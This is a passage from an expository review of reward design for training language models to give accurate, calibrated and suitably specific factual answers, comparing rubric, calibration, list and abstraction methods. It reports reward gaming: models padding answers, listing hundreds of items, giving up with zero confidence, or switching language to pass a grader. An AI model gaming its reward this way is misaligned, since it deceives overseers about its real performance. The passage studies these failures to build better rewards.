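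*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tested a simpler case, in which a small Qwen model had to satisfy two constraints, such as starting the answer with a verb. Giving half a point for each constraint could hold back learning compared with rewarding only answers that met both. This may be because of how GRPO calculates advantages. If two answers in a group of four meet one constraint and the others meet neither, the half-right answers get an advantage of +1, so training reinforces them even if they are no closer to meeting the second constraint. With a pass-or-fail reward, the model would have learned nothing from that group. That avoids reinforcing a wrong habit but also misses the chance to reinforce a useful first step.

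These results may not carry over to long factual answers. A model can often satisfy every constraint in a short list, but it may be unable to write a 30-claim biography with no errors.

*ConRub-Med* (2026) suggests that a reward can discourage padding while still giving partial credit. The researchers compared ordinary rubric marks, where each criterion is either met or not, with a version that deducts credit when an answer gets the content of a criterion wrong. With deductions, a long answer full of guesses risks losing points. The ordinary marks gave higher rewards in training (0.78 to 0.80, against 0.75) but a lower average on medical tests (49.3, against 51.5). The model trained with deductions also wrote the shortest answers of those compared.

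### The case for graded rewards

Ahmadi and colleagues trained a model on questions about heart conditions. They defend partial credit by arguing that a pass-or-fail mark throws away information. An answer that meets 17 of 18 criteria gets the same zero as one that meets none. If every answer in a group gets zero, the model learns nothing from that group under GRPO. In their data, only 21 of 6,000 answers would have received a pass-or-fail reward, while 62.2% received some reward under graded scoring. With six answers per question, those 21 passes could have produced a learning signal for at most 21 of 1,000 questions.

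They designed two graded rewards. Let s be the share of the positive points an answer earns, and ρ the share of the negative points it incurs. The hybrid reward is

reward = max(0, 15s − 4.5ρ) + 5 if the answer meets every positive criterion and no negative one

With 18 equally weighted positive criteria, meeting 17 earns about 14.2 and meeting all 18 earns 20. Each of the first 17 criteria adds 0.83, and the last adds 5.83, so this reward is partly pass-or-fail. The second reward takes the number of criteria, n, into account:

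reward = 20 × max(0, s − 0.5ρ)^1.2 × (1 + 0.2 × log(1 + n) ÷ log 26)

Ahmadi and colleagues say that the last factor makes the model learn more from questions with long rubrics. It can't do this under GRPO, because n is the same for every answer to a question. The factor therefore multiplies all the rewards in a group equally, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels it out. The results fit this, since accuracy was 50.2% with the second reward and 49.8% with the hybrid.

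Both did much better than Gunjal and colleagues' explicit and implicit rubric rewards, which reached 39.6% and 41.2%, up from 36.2%. But these rewards are all graded. The main results include no model trained on a pass-or-fail reward, so the case against such a reward rests on how rarely answers would have passed. That is a strong objection to requiring every item on a long rubric, but a weaker one to binary RAR, which doesn't require an answer to include anything.

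### A second comparison of the two rewards

*Only Say What You Know* compares binary RAR with the VeriScore reward, which also includes terms for detail and relevance. The researchers trained five models with each reward and scored them on five sets of questions that call for long answers. The score is an F1 that combines precision with a recall based on the number of supported claims.

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
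|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards' results never differ by more than 0.7 points, and neither reward helps the two smaller Qwen models much. With binary RAR, Qwen3-8B's precision rose from 60.2% to 62.7% and its recall fell from 79.4% to 76.2%, as expected from a reward that favours caution. But precision fell slightly for three of the five models. The Llama models' gains came entirely from recall, which binary RAR doesn't reward. Those gains may be partly due to the extra training the researchers gave these models beforehand to teach them to reason.

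The results differ most from the original experiments on biographies. Binary RAR originally raised Qwen3-8B's precision from 23.8% to 54.2%, but in the second team's experiments precision went from 30.7% to 29.6%. The two teams used different fact-checkers, and the second team had less reason to tune binary RAR carefully because it was testing it as a rival to its own method. Tuning could account for much of the gap, since a threefold change in β was enough to ruin the original results, but the large gains still can't yet be called reliable.

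The second team's own method works on the model's reasoning before it answers. VeriScore rates each step of the reasoning, a program labels the step reliable or unreliable, and GPT-5 rewrites the answer to rely only on the reliable steps. The model then learns to produce both the labels and the more cautious answer. The researchers justify the labels with a simple rule. If stating a true claim gains u₁ and stating a false one costs u₂, a claim is worth stating when its probability of being true is at least

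u₂ ÷ (u₁ + u₂)

If a false claim lowers the reward as much as a true one raises it, the confidence threshold for including a claim is 50%. Binary RAR gives no reward for an extra true claim, so u₁ is zero and the threshold is 100%. It therefore depends heavily on the drift penalty to keep the model making claims. With the labelled reasoning, Qwen3-8B's precision rose from 60.2% to 70.8%, while its recall fell from 79.4% to 73.1%.

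## Rewarding a set of answers with stated confidence

Under a pass-or-fail mark, a model can only state an uncertain claim or leave it out. Advocates of stated confidence want the model to give the claim with the probability that it is right. For the patient with a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, the model might answer "appendicitis, 60%; kidney stone, 25%". (A model can also convey uncertainty by making a less specific claim, as the next section explains.) The reward must then encourage both honest probabilities and a good choice of answers.

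### One answer with one confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method for single answers called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about the question, gives an answer and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a forecaster's probabilities are. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q².

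Suppose the answer has a probability p of being correct. The expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The stated confidence q appears only in the last term, which subtracts nothing when q equals p, so the model does best to state its confidence honestly. The other term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct earns 0.49 on average if the model states 70% confidence, 0.45 if it states 50% and 0.40 if it states 100%. The usual reward of 1 or 0 would average 0.7 whatever confidence the model stated, so the model would have no incentive to express uncertainty.

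The two parts of the reward must be weighted correctly. With the squared error alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence in it. If the squared error counts double, an honest answer earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below one half, so the model does better to give up on those questions.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that models do learn this trick. They trained a small Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed two of the paragraphs at random before training, so some questions lacked necessary information.

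| Reward | Accuracy, easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Log loss is another standard measure of forecasts, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. With log loss in the reward, a model scores higher by giving up whenever its chance of being correct is below about 65%. Models sometimes gave up by answering "Unknown" with zero confidence, which is honest but unhelpful. They didn't always learn to do this. Doubling the squared-error penalty made almost no difference on one collection of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another.

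The RLCR reward is also closely related to abstention rewards. Imagine an exam that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A candidate should answer only when the chance of being correct is above t. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging the scores from such exams over many values of t produces a reward for honest confidence. If each t has a weight of 2(1 − t), the average is exactly the RLCR reward. Stating a confidence of 0.7 is like answering on every exam with a threshold below 0.7 and abstaining on the rest. A reader can then apply a threshold that suits the occasion, whereas an ordinary abstention reward sets one threshold for everyone.

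Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR and measured the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy. On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the gap was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after RLCR, and accuracy was nearly the same (63.0% and 62.1%). Most of this improvement came from the reward. Telling the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence only reduced the gap to 0.34.

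The improvement carried over less well to six other sets of questions. The gap there was 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 with RLCR, so stated confidence was still far from accurate. The squared error may also be unnecessary. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines it with other confidence rewards and reports that removing it had little effect or even helped.

### Several answers at once

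Puri and colleagues extended this method to sets. The model reasons once and then lists exactly K different answers, with K set to 3 in the main experiments. The simpler version of the reward is the number of listed answers that appear in the answer key. If the key has only one answer, the reward is 1 when the list contains it. A response that lists the same answer more than once gets no reward.

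The full version adds a confidence for each answer and subtracts the average squared error:

reward = number of correct answers − average of (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

Here qᵢ is the confidence stated for answer i, and cᵢ is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The earlier derivation applies to each answer separately, so the best policy is to list the K answers most likely to be correct and state an honest probability for each.

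The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on three kinds of task. DDXPlus describes patients' symptoms and history, and its answer key lists every plausible diagnosis. The modified HotpotQA has one correct answer per question but leaves out one or both of the relevant paragraphs. MBPP contains small programming tasks that can be solved in several ways. For comparison, the researchers sampled three separate answers from a model trained to give only one.

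| Task | Training | Average correct | First answer correct | Tokens for three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | Single answer | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 |
| | Set | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 |
| | Set with confidence | 0.77 | 0.43 | 510 |
| HotpotQA | Single answer | 0.17 | 0.19 | 1,466 |
| | Set | 0.27 | 0.19 | 544 |
| | Set with confidence | 0.27 | 0.19 | 622 |
| MBPP | Single answer | 0.98 | 0.29 | 512 |
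| | Set | 1.35 | 0.49 | 235 |
| | Set with confidence | 1.38 | 0.48 | 251 |

Models trained on sets found more correct answers on all three tasks, usually with about half the text. This is partly because separate samples often repeat one another. Asking the single-answer model for a list removed nearly all the repetition but raised its DDXPlus figure only to 0.67, so training on sets also helped.

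On DDXPlus, the first answer became less accurate. The reward doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so it doesn't train the model to put its best answer first. The drop in accuracy matters to anyone who reads only the first answer, though the programming results show that it isn't inevitable.

The DDXPlus figures are hard to interpret because Puri and colleagues call 0.79 the average number of correct answers, but their formula divides by K, which would make it a share. In a separate test, the measure fell from 0.78 with two answers to 0.62 with five, even though their graph shows the number of correct answers rising. Both can be true only if the measure is a share, since 78% of two is about 1.6 answers and 62% of five is 3.1. But if 0.79 is also a share, the first answer would be correct much less often than the other two, unless the researchers judged it by a stricter standard. The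 programming figure of 1.35 must be a count, because a share can't exceed 1.

The confidence term worked well on DDXPlus. The researchers compared the model's implied confidence that at least one answer was correct with how often this was true, and the average gap fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gap fell from 0.44 to 0.26 on the programming tasks, but only from 0.47 to 0.44 on HotpotQA. The HotpotQA model tended to give three confidences that added up to 1. The correct answer was in the list less than 30% of the time, so the total should usually have been far lower.

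The reward only weakly discouraged this behavior. If each of three answers has a 9% chance of being correct, stating 33% for each lowers the expected reward by only about 0.06, while finding the correct answer adds one point.

The meaning of a stated probability is also unclear when the key lists plausible diagnoses. In one published example, a man is coughing up blood, and the key lists nine conditions. The trained model answered pulmonary embolism (0.45), pneumonia (0.35) and tuberculosis (0.20), and the last two are on the list. A doctor would read 0.35 as the chance that the man has pneumonia. But the reward trains the model to state the chance that the key includes pneumonia, which could be close to 1 even if he probably has something else.

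### How long the list should be

Puri and colleagues fix the length of the list because their reward would otherwise favour listing everything. Suppose a question has four valid answers and the model can choose how many to give:

| List | Number correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 0 wrong | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 right, 1 wrong | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 right, 4 wrong | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

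A raw count ranks the last list highest, although half of it is wrong. Precision ranks the first list highest, and F1 the second. The confidence term doesn't solve the problem. Under the RLCR formula, an extra answer whose stated confidence matches its probability p of being correct adds p² to the reward on average. Since p² is never negative, the model could keep adding unlikely answers without lowering its expected reward. Fixing the number of answers, K, prevents this, but a list of three must include two wrong answers when only one is valid, and must leave out six valid answers when there are nine.

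Another solution is to give +1 for each correct item and −λ for each wrong one. By the same rule as for stating a claim in the previous section, an item with a probability p of being correct is then worth listing only if

p > λ ÷ (1 + λ)

Everything is worth listing when λ is 0, and the threshold rises to 75% when λ is 3. F1 also has a threshold, but it changes with the list. If a list has n items, R of them correct, and the question has N valid answers, F1 is 2R/(n + N). Adding an item raises the expected F1 if its probability of being correct is above R/(n + N), half the current F1. For the list with three right and one wrong, the threshold is 37.5%. It can never be above 50%, so F1 suits a search for possibilities better than a list readers will treat as established.

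Models learn to pad their answers when the reward allows it. In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B to answer questions with a search engine and compared three ways of matching an answer to the key. The first required an exact match, the second required only that the key appear somewhere in the answer, and the third used an F1 score based on the words the answer and key share.

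| Reward | Answers containing the key | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 39.7% | 36.3% |
| Key appears in the answer | 59.5% | 50.5% |
| Word-overlap F1 | 60.6% | 53.0% |

These are averages over three test sets. When the answer key only had to appear somewhere in the response, the model often wrote long answers full of unrelated information. Requiring an exact match prevented this but led to the worst results, even when scored by exact match, perhaps because it treats a correct answer in different words as completely wrong. Word-overlap F1 gives such answers partial credit and still penalizes padding.

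*Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues, 2025) studied ranked lists of answers to medical questions. Each question had one answer in the key, and the list could be any length. One reward gave full marks if the key answer appeared anywhere in the list. Another gave 1/r if it appeared in position r, so second place earned 0.5 and tenth place 0.1. Both rewards compared the wording of the answers. A third also gave 1/r but used a language model to decide whether two answers meant the same thing.

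| Reward | Key answer in the list | Average of 1/r | Items per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 40.0% | 0.33 | 2.4 |
| Key answer anywhere | 56.6% | 0.40 | 5.9 |
| 1/r, by wording | 61.6% | 0.45 | 17.0 |
| 1/r, by meaning | 60.9% | 0.49 | 4.5 |

Unlike the set reward, the 1/r rewards encourage the model to put its best answer early. However, adding an item at the end can't lower the reward, since it doesn't change the position of anything above it. Four other models trained with the two wording-based rewards produced lists averaging more than 700 items, partly through repetition. Comparing by meaning probably kept lists short because the model no longer gained by listing the same diagnosis in several wordings.

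Asking for a single answer didn't prevent this either. When the reward only required the answer to contain the reference diagnosis, the model often put several diagnoses in the space meant for one. A stricter language-model judge marked 43.2% of its answers correct before training and 25.2% after.

### Requests with more than one reading

A list of answers to an ambiguous question is of little use unless the reader knows which interpretation each one answers. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, therefore trained a model to pair every answer with an interpretation. In one conversation about the history of Silesia, a person asks when Bohemia ruled there and then "What other state ruled it?" The second question could mean the state before Bohemia (Greater Moravia), the state after it (the early Polish state) or the ruler in the 14th century (the Holy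 Roman Empire).

The reward is recall if the key has several answers, which marks the question as ambiguous, and precision if it has only one, which marks the question as clear. The model can give at most five interpretations. The reward never checks these interpretations, so training needs only the answers. Human judges still found that about 90% of the interpretations fitted their answers in a sample of ambiguous questions.

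Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3 4B separately on conversations and on requests to search a database. They compared this with giving the untrained model the same instructions, and with fine-tuning it to imitate correct answers:

| Task | Training | Recall, ambiguous | All answers found, ambiguous | Precision, ambiguous | Precision, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Instructions only | 62.3% | 45.5% | 42.7% | 40.6% |
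| | Imitation | 48.1% | 20.3% | 70.3% | 70.6% |
| | Recall and precision reward | 78.1% | 61.0% | 53.5% | 40.7% |
| Databases | Instructions only | 22.5% | 3.8% | 30.8% | 18.8% |
| | Imitation | 68.5% | 58.8% | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| | Recall and precision reward | 82.4% | 74.1% | 77.5% | 74.7% |

The reward worked well for databases. On a collection of database requests that the model hadn't trained on, it found every valid answer for 49.1% of the requests, compared with 9.1% after imitation. For conversations, the reward greatly improved recall, but most of the model's answers to clear questions were still spurious.

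The mix of training questions may explain this. A second answer cuts the reward from 1 to 0.5 if the question is clear, but a correct second answer raises it from 0.5 to 1 if the question has two valid answers. A model that can't tell the two kinds of question apart should therefore give a second answer when that answer is more than 50% likely to be valid. Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous examples, which were only about 11% of the original conversation data, until they made up three quarters of the training questions. They argue that giving extra interpretations is safer than silently choosing a wrong one, which is reasonable when the reader has time to choose among them.

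A model could also ask what the person means. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave 1,000 questions from AmbigQA to ten models, the newest of which was GPT-4.1. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. The models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of this apparent recognition was just a tendency to say "ambiguous". When asked to answer the questions, even the models most likely to seek clarification did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

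Newer models ask for clarification more often. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) took 142 factual questions and removed the main thing each one referred to, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. When they answered, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions, and only 5.7% of their answers mentioned the missing information or stated an assumption. The researchers told the models to be concise and turned their reasoning down or off, which may have discouraged questions.

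Missing information can be harder to notice than ambiguity. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) explains that an ambiguous request contains its competing readings, whereas a request with a missing fact may look complete. Missing information doesn't always lead to a false answer. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) removed one key detail from requests to AI research agents and found that their reports covered less of what the person wanted, but the cited claims showed no sign of more invented content.

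Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, found that probes of a model's internal activity could often detect missing information. But using the probes to decide when to ask a clarifying question didn't reliably improve the final answers, mainly because the models made poor use of the replies. Rewarding clarifying questions may therefore not be enough on its own. The list rewards in this section give no credit for such questions, because they match nothing in the answer key.

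### When the key leaves out correct answers

All of these rewards count a correct answer as wrong if it is missing from the key. Taveekitworachai and colleagues rechecked their best-ranking model's lists for 1,149 medical exam questions against an expert-compiled key with several valid answers. In 43 cases, a list marked wrong under the original key contained a valid answer.

Such omissions do more damage under some rewards than others. Suppose four answers are valid but the key contains only two. A list of all four gets an F1 of 0.67, while a list of only the two in the key gets 1. Training on F1 would then teach the model to leave out two correct answers. If K is fixed and the reward only counts matches with the key, an unlisted correct answer earns nothing but isn't penalised.

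Penalties for wrong items can make the problem of an incomplete answer key much worse. If the key omits 30% of valid answers at random, even an answer the model is certain of has only a 70% chance of matching. With λ at 3, an item needs a 75% chance of matching to be worth listing, so the model does best to list nothing. Under RLCR, the model would learn to state 70% confidence in answers it knows to be correct.

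Developers increasingly use language models to write answer keys, and the models often omit valid answers. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models of various sizes short lists of words and simple rules, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged one word at a time or listed all the words that fit. Across the sizes tested, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing. Omissions are hard to catch in review because a reviewer has to think of the missing answer. When the researchers planted errors in keys, models noticed wrong additions six to seven times as often as omissions.

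Chen, Chen and colleagues also trained models with these keys. On the word-rule task, a model-written key lowered accuracy by 1.9 points compared with a complete one. The loss was small because the key contained 93% of the valid answers. On a synonym task, accuracy fell by 18.5 points, but the researchers measured accuracy against a dictionary that also omits some synonyms.

When a simple rule defines the valid answers, a model can avoid the problem by writing the rule as a program instead of listing the answers. No such rule exists for plausible diagnoses or the readings of an ambiguous question. Since models judge answers better than they list them, one alternative is to collect many candidates and have a model check each one. Chen, Chen and colleagues tried this, and the repaired answer keys were no better than the originals. Zhang and colleagues had more success in *A²Search*, where the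 checking models could also use search results.

Training can appear to go well even with a faulty answer key. In an extreme test, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) used a grader that rejected every answer written in English. A Qwen model progressed slowly at first, then learned to answer in Chinese and improved. If a key consistently omits one valid diagnosis, a model could likewise learn to stop suggesting it, and its score would rise.

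## When a vague answer earns more than a specific one

A model that is unsure of a detail can state how confident it is, as in the previous section, or it can give a less specific answer. If it doesn't know the day someone was born, it can give the year. Whether training encourages this depends on how the reward scores true answers that differ in detail.

### The safest answer claims the least

"Barack Obama was born in 1961" is true whenever "Barack Obama was born on August 4, 1961" is true, and it would also be true if he had been born on August 5 of that year. The vaguer statement is therefore at least as probable as the specific one, and the same holds for any claim and a weaker one that follows from it. If a reward gives 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, the expected reward is the probability that the answer is true, so replacing a claim with a weaker one can never lower the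 expected reward.

A reward for truth alone favours the vaguer answer whenever the model might be wrong about the specific one. A model that is certain of the date earns 1 whether it gives the date or the year, so the reward gives it no reason to prefer either.

Suppose someone asks for the birth date of a little-known person, and the model can answer at four levels of detail. The probabilities and credits in this table are invented:

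| Answer | Chance of being true | Credit | Truth alone | Credit when true | Credit when true, −4 when false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact date | 0.50 | 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Month and year | 0.70 | 3 | 0.70 | **2.10** | 0.90 |
| Year | 0.90 | 2 | 0.90 | 1.80 | **1.40** |
| Century | 0.99 | 0.5 | **0.99** | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The last three columns show the expected reward under three rules. The highest expected reward goes to the century when only truth is rewarded, to the month when a true answer earns its credit, and to the year when a false answer also loses 4 points.

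If p is the chance that an answer is true, v its credit and c the penalty for a false answer, then

expected reward = p × v − (1 − p) × c = p × (v + c) − c

The final −c is the same for every answer, so only p × (v + c) affects the ranking. As c grows, differences in credit matter less and differences in probability matter more. In this example, the month is best when c is below 1.5, the year when c is between 1.5 and 14.5, and the century when c is between 14.5 and 49.5. Above 49.5, even the century loses points on average, so the model does best to say nothing. The exact date is never the best answer, whatever the penalty, because even with c = 0 it would need a credit above 4.2 to beat the month.

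Somebody has to choose these numbers, and the right choice depends on what the reader needs. A clerk matching medical records needs the exact date, and a wrong one would cause problems, while someone placing a lawyer in a historical period needs only the decade.

The rewards in earlier sections make this choice implicitly. If the answer key contains only the exact date and the grader is strict, the date earns an expected reward of 0.5 and the other three answers earn nothing, so the model learns to guess. Factual precision and a pass-or-fail mark treat all true claims alike, so they favour the century, the answer most likely to be true. The reward for honest confidence also favours the century if the grader accepts coarser answers as correct, because its expected value is p², which is 0.98 for the century and 0.25 for the date. With a rubric, the result depends on how the criterion is worded.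 If the criterion requires the year of birth, the first three answers all satisfy it when they are true, and the year is the most likely of them to be true.

### Evasion or an honest report

Some researchers regard vagueness mainly as a way of avoiding the question. Lin, Hilton and Evans addressed this in TruthfulQA, a 2021 test built around common misconceptions. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" got full marks for truth. They therefore also marked each answer for informativeness, and that reply failed.

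*Can Language Models Be Specific?* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives "Paris is located on the earth" as an example of a correct but meaningless statement. The paper tested GPT-2 and similar early models on more than 20,000 incomplete sentences, such as "Toronto is located in", each with a more specific and a less specific correct ending (here Ontario and Canada). On average, the models gave the more specific ending the higher probability about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. These models had only been trained to predict text, and their preference for detail was weak enough that a reward for truth alone would have had little to overcome.

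AI companies now have written policies on this. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, treats deliberately vague or noncommittal answers given to avoid controversy or placate someone as "epistemic cowardice" and a failure of honesty. Anthropic also wants Claude to acknowledge what it doesn't know. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for ChatGPT, puts helpfulness first among its general principles. The rules of an earlier version, which thezvi listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, include "Do not lie" and, as a lower-ranked guideline, "Express uncertainty".

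Anthropic's rule depends on why the model is vague. Answering "He was born in the 1950s" is cowardly if the model knows the date, but honest otherwise, and a grader sees the same words in both cases.

In a 1995 study of the "graininess" of judgment, the psychologists Yaniv and Foster argued that people who estimate a quantity trade accuracy against informativeness when they decide how wide a range to give. People who receive such estimates make the same trade, and often accept errors in return for precision. Told that the US government had spent $22.5 billion on education in a certain year, most people preferred an estimate of $18–20 billion to one of $20–40 billion, although only the second contained the right figure. A reward based on people's preferences could therefore punish honest vagueness.

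Yona and colleagues (see the first section) found that language models tend to give answers that are too specific. To address this, they sample several answers and combine them into one that keeps only the detail the answers share. For ChatGPT's conflicting birth dates for Mark Bils, the combined answer would be "1958".

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, give this view a basis in logic. They treat a claim as committing the speaker to the set of possible worlds in which it is true. A vaguer claim commits the speaker to a larger set, and saying nothing leaves every world possible, so vagueness is a partial form of abstention. They think a vaguer claim is often clearer than a hedge such as "possibly Los Angeles", because readers differ over what "possibly" means but can see exactly what a broad claim rules out.

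Both camps can agree that a model should give the full date if it is confident of the date, and just the year if it is confident only of the year. The birth-date example suggests that a grader may be able to reward this without knowing how confident the model is. When the reward combines credit for detail with a penalty for error, the model's own probabilities determine its best answer, and a model that is more confident of the date will give more detail. This requires a sensible measure of detail, which most graders lack.

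### Making uncertain claims less specific

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) proposes such a measure, along with a method called Selective Abstraction, which makes uncertain details vaguer instead of deleting them. The paper cites a February 2023 demonstration in which Google's Bard chatbot said that the James Webb Space Telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The first such pictures were already nearly two decades old. If Bard had said only that the telescope had taken pictures of such planets, the answer would have been true and still informative.

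The method has five steps:

1. The model writes an answer and splits it into atomic claims.
2. It states its confidence in each claim.
3. For every claim below a chosen confidence threshold, it writes an "abstraction sequence", a series of versions that are each less specific than the one before and end with saying nothing. It states its confidence in each version.
4. A program keeps the most specific version whose confidence is above the threshold.
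5. The model joins the chosen versions into a readable text.

If the probabilities in the birth-date example were the model's stated confidences, a threshold of 0.60 would select the month, 0.85 the year and 0.95 the century, while 0.995 would remove the claim. This rule does not account for how much information is lost at each step, so it would replace the year with the century to gain a few points of confidence, even though the reader learns very little from the century.

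To measure the loss, Goren and colleagues ask how far a claim narrows down the things it could be about. For a claim about a person, let N be the number of people in Wikidata, a large public database, and n the number who fit the description. The information in the claim is

I = 1 − log(n) ÷ log(N)

Wikidata listed 12,352,844 people at the time of the query, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. "Is a person" scores 0, a description that fits half of the people listed scores about 0.04, and one that fits a single person scores 1.

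They applied the method to answers from five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and compared it with deleting every claim below the threshold. By varying the threshold, they could plot the share of unsupported claims against the share of the original information that remained. The area under this curve summarises the trade-off, and a smaller area is better:

| Questions | Area when deleting claims | Area with Selective Abstraction | Average reduction | Largest reduction |
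|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47.2 | 38.5 | 20.7% | 35.61% |
| LongFact | 25.8 | 22.1 | 13.2% | 20.4% |

Selective Abstraction improved on deletion for all five models on both sets of questions. The ordered sequence of versions contributed less. In a simpler method, the model rewrote each uncertain claim to be less specific without producing a sequence. Selective Abstraction beat this method by only 7.1% on biographies and 8.3% on LongFact, and did very slightly worse in one of the ten comparisons. Most of the benefit seems to come from weakening claims one at a time, with or without a sequence.

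When Goren and colleagues told models to match their detail to their uncertainty while writing, error rates were 12.0 percentage points higher on biographies and 9.6 points higher on LongFact than with Selective Abstraction at the same level of information. People and judge models generally preferred Selective Abstraction's revised answers to the originals, so the missing detail did not usually make the answers less useful.

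Selective Abstraction changes an answer after the model has written it, rather than rewarding or changing the model. Its information measure could set the credits in a reward like the one in the birth-date example, but Goren and colleagues use it only for testing. As a reward, it would have a weakness, because it measures how rare a property is, regardless of whether anyone asked about it. Saying that Leon Wildes co-produced a particular play would earn more credit than saying he was an immigration lawyer, since far fewer people co-produced that play.

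### Broadening an answer until it is probably true

Selective Abstraction relies on the confidence a model states. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme instead infer confidence from how often the model repeats the same answer. They asked Llama 3 8B, a small open model, each question 100 times and grouped the answers by meaning. The largest group supplied the initial answer. A second model then added other groups in order of similarity to that answer, and GPT-4o wrote a claim that covered all the groups added so far and excluded the rest.

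They add similar answers before common ones because a scattered set is hard to describe. If the model's most common date for Brexit is 2020, they add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often, because "2019 or 2020" is a more natural broader claim than "2016 or 2020". For the birthplace of the performer Pepi Litman, the claims broadened from Kyiv to "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine".

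The last step is to decide how broad a claim should be. The researchers use half of their questions, whose answers they know, to find what share of the 100 samples a claim must cover to reach a chosen accuracy. Their statistical method, a relative of conformal prediction, guarantees with a probability chosen in advance that accuracy on new questions of the same kind will also reach the target. The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, not to any particular answer.

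On SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, accuracy rose steadily as the claims became broader. Accuracy on the unused half of the questions stayed just above the guaranteed minimum, so the method broadened claims little more than necessary. The pattern held for 4,289 questions people typed into Google. When the researchers simply asked the model to make its claim less specific, it often replaced a name with "someone" or "something", and the required level of confidence had little effect on its answers.

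They also report that their method gives a small model higher accuracy on SimpleQA than GPT-4o, which scored 38.2%. That comparison is weak evidence of how much the models know, because they changed the grading instructions to accept answers less specific than the key, and the small model gave broader answers under those instructions. The entailment argument implies that almost any model could raise its score this way.

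They also trained Llama 3 8B to do the rewriting, using 3,770 examples from the two sets of questions. The trained model takes a claim and a required level of confidence, then rewrites the claim to match that level. It raised the factual precision of biographies, which this training had not included, and followed the required level much better than the untrained model did. It correctly left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every level shown.

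In a second, less reassuring published example, the model was given the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994. It kept the full date at the lowest confidence level and gave only the year at the next. At the level above that, it wrote that he was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate". This is nearly meaningless, and it doesn't follow from the original claim, since May 8 is not an unusual birthday. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme acknowledge that their prompts do not guarantee that each claim follows from the more specific one before it. They calibrate on measured accuracy partly for that reason, but accuracy doesn't measure whether a claim is worth making.

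### Scores inflated by empty claims

A model can also keep its uncertain claims and raise its factual precision by padding the answer, as the section on pass-or-fail marks explained. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined two kinds of padding: trivial facts ("Joe Biden is a human") and safe facts repeated in different words.

They built these answers on purpose. They wrote examples of trivial and repetitive biographies and fine-tuned two models to imitate them, Mistral 7B and the much weaker GPT-2 from 2019. The experiment therefore shows that the scores are easy to inflate, but it can't show that a model rewarded for precision would find these tricks by itself. The table gives factual precision with and without their remedy, a filter called Core:

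| Text | Biographies, FActScore | With Core | Medical questions, SAFE | With Core |
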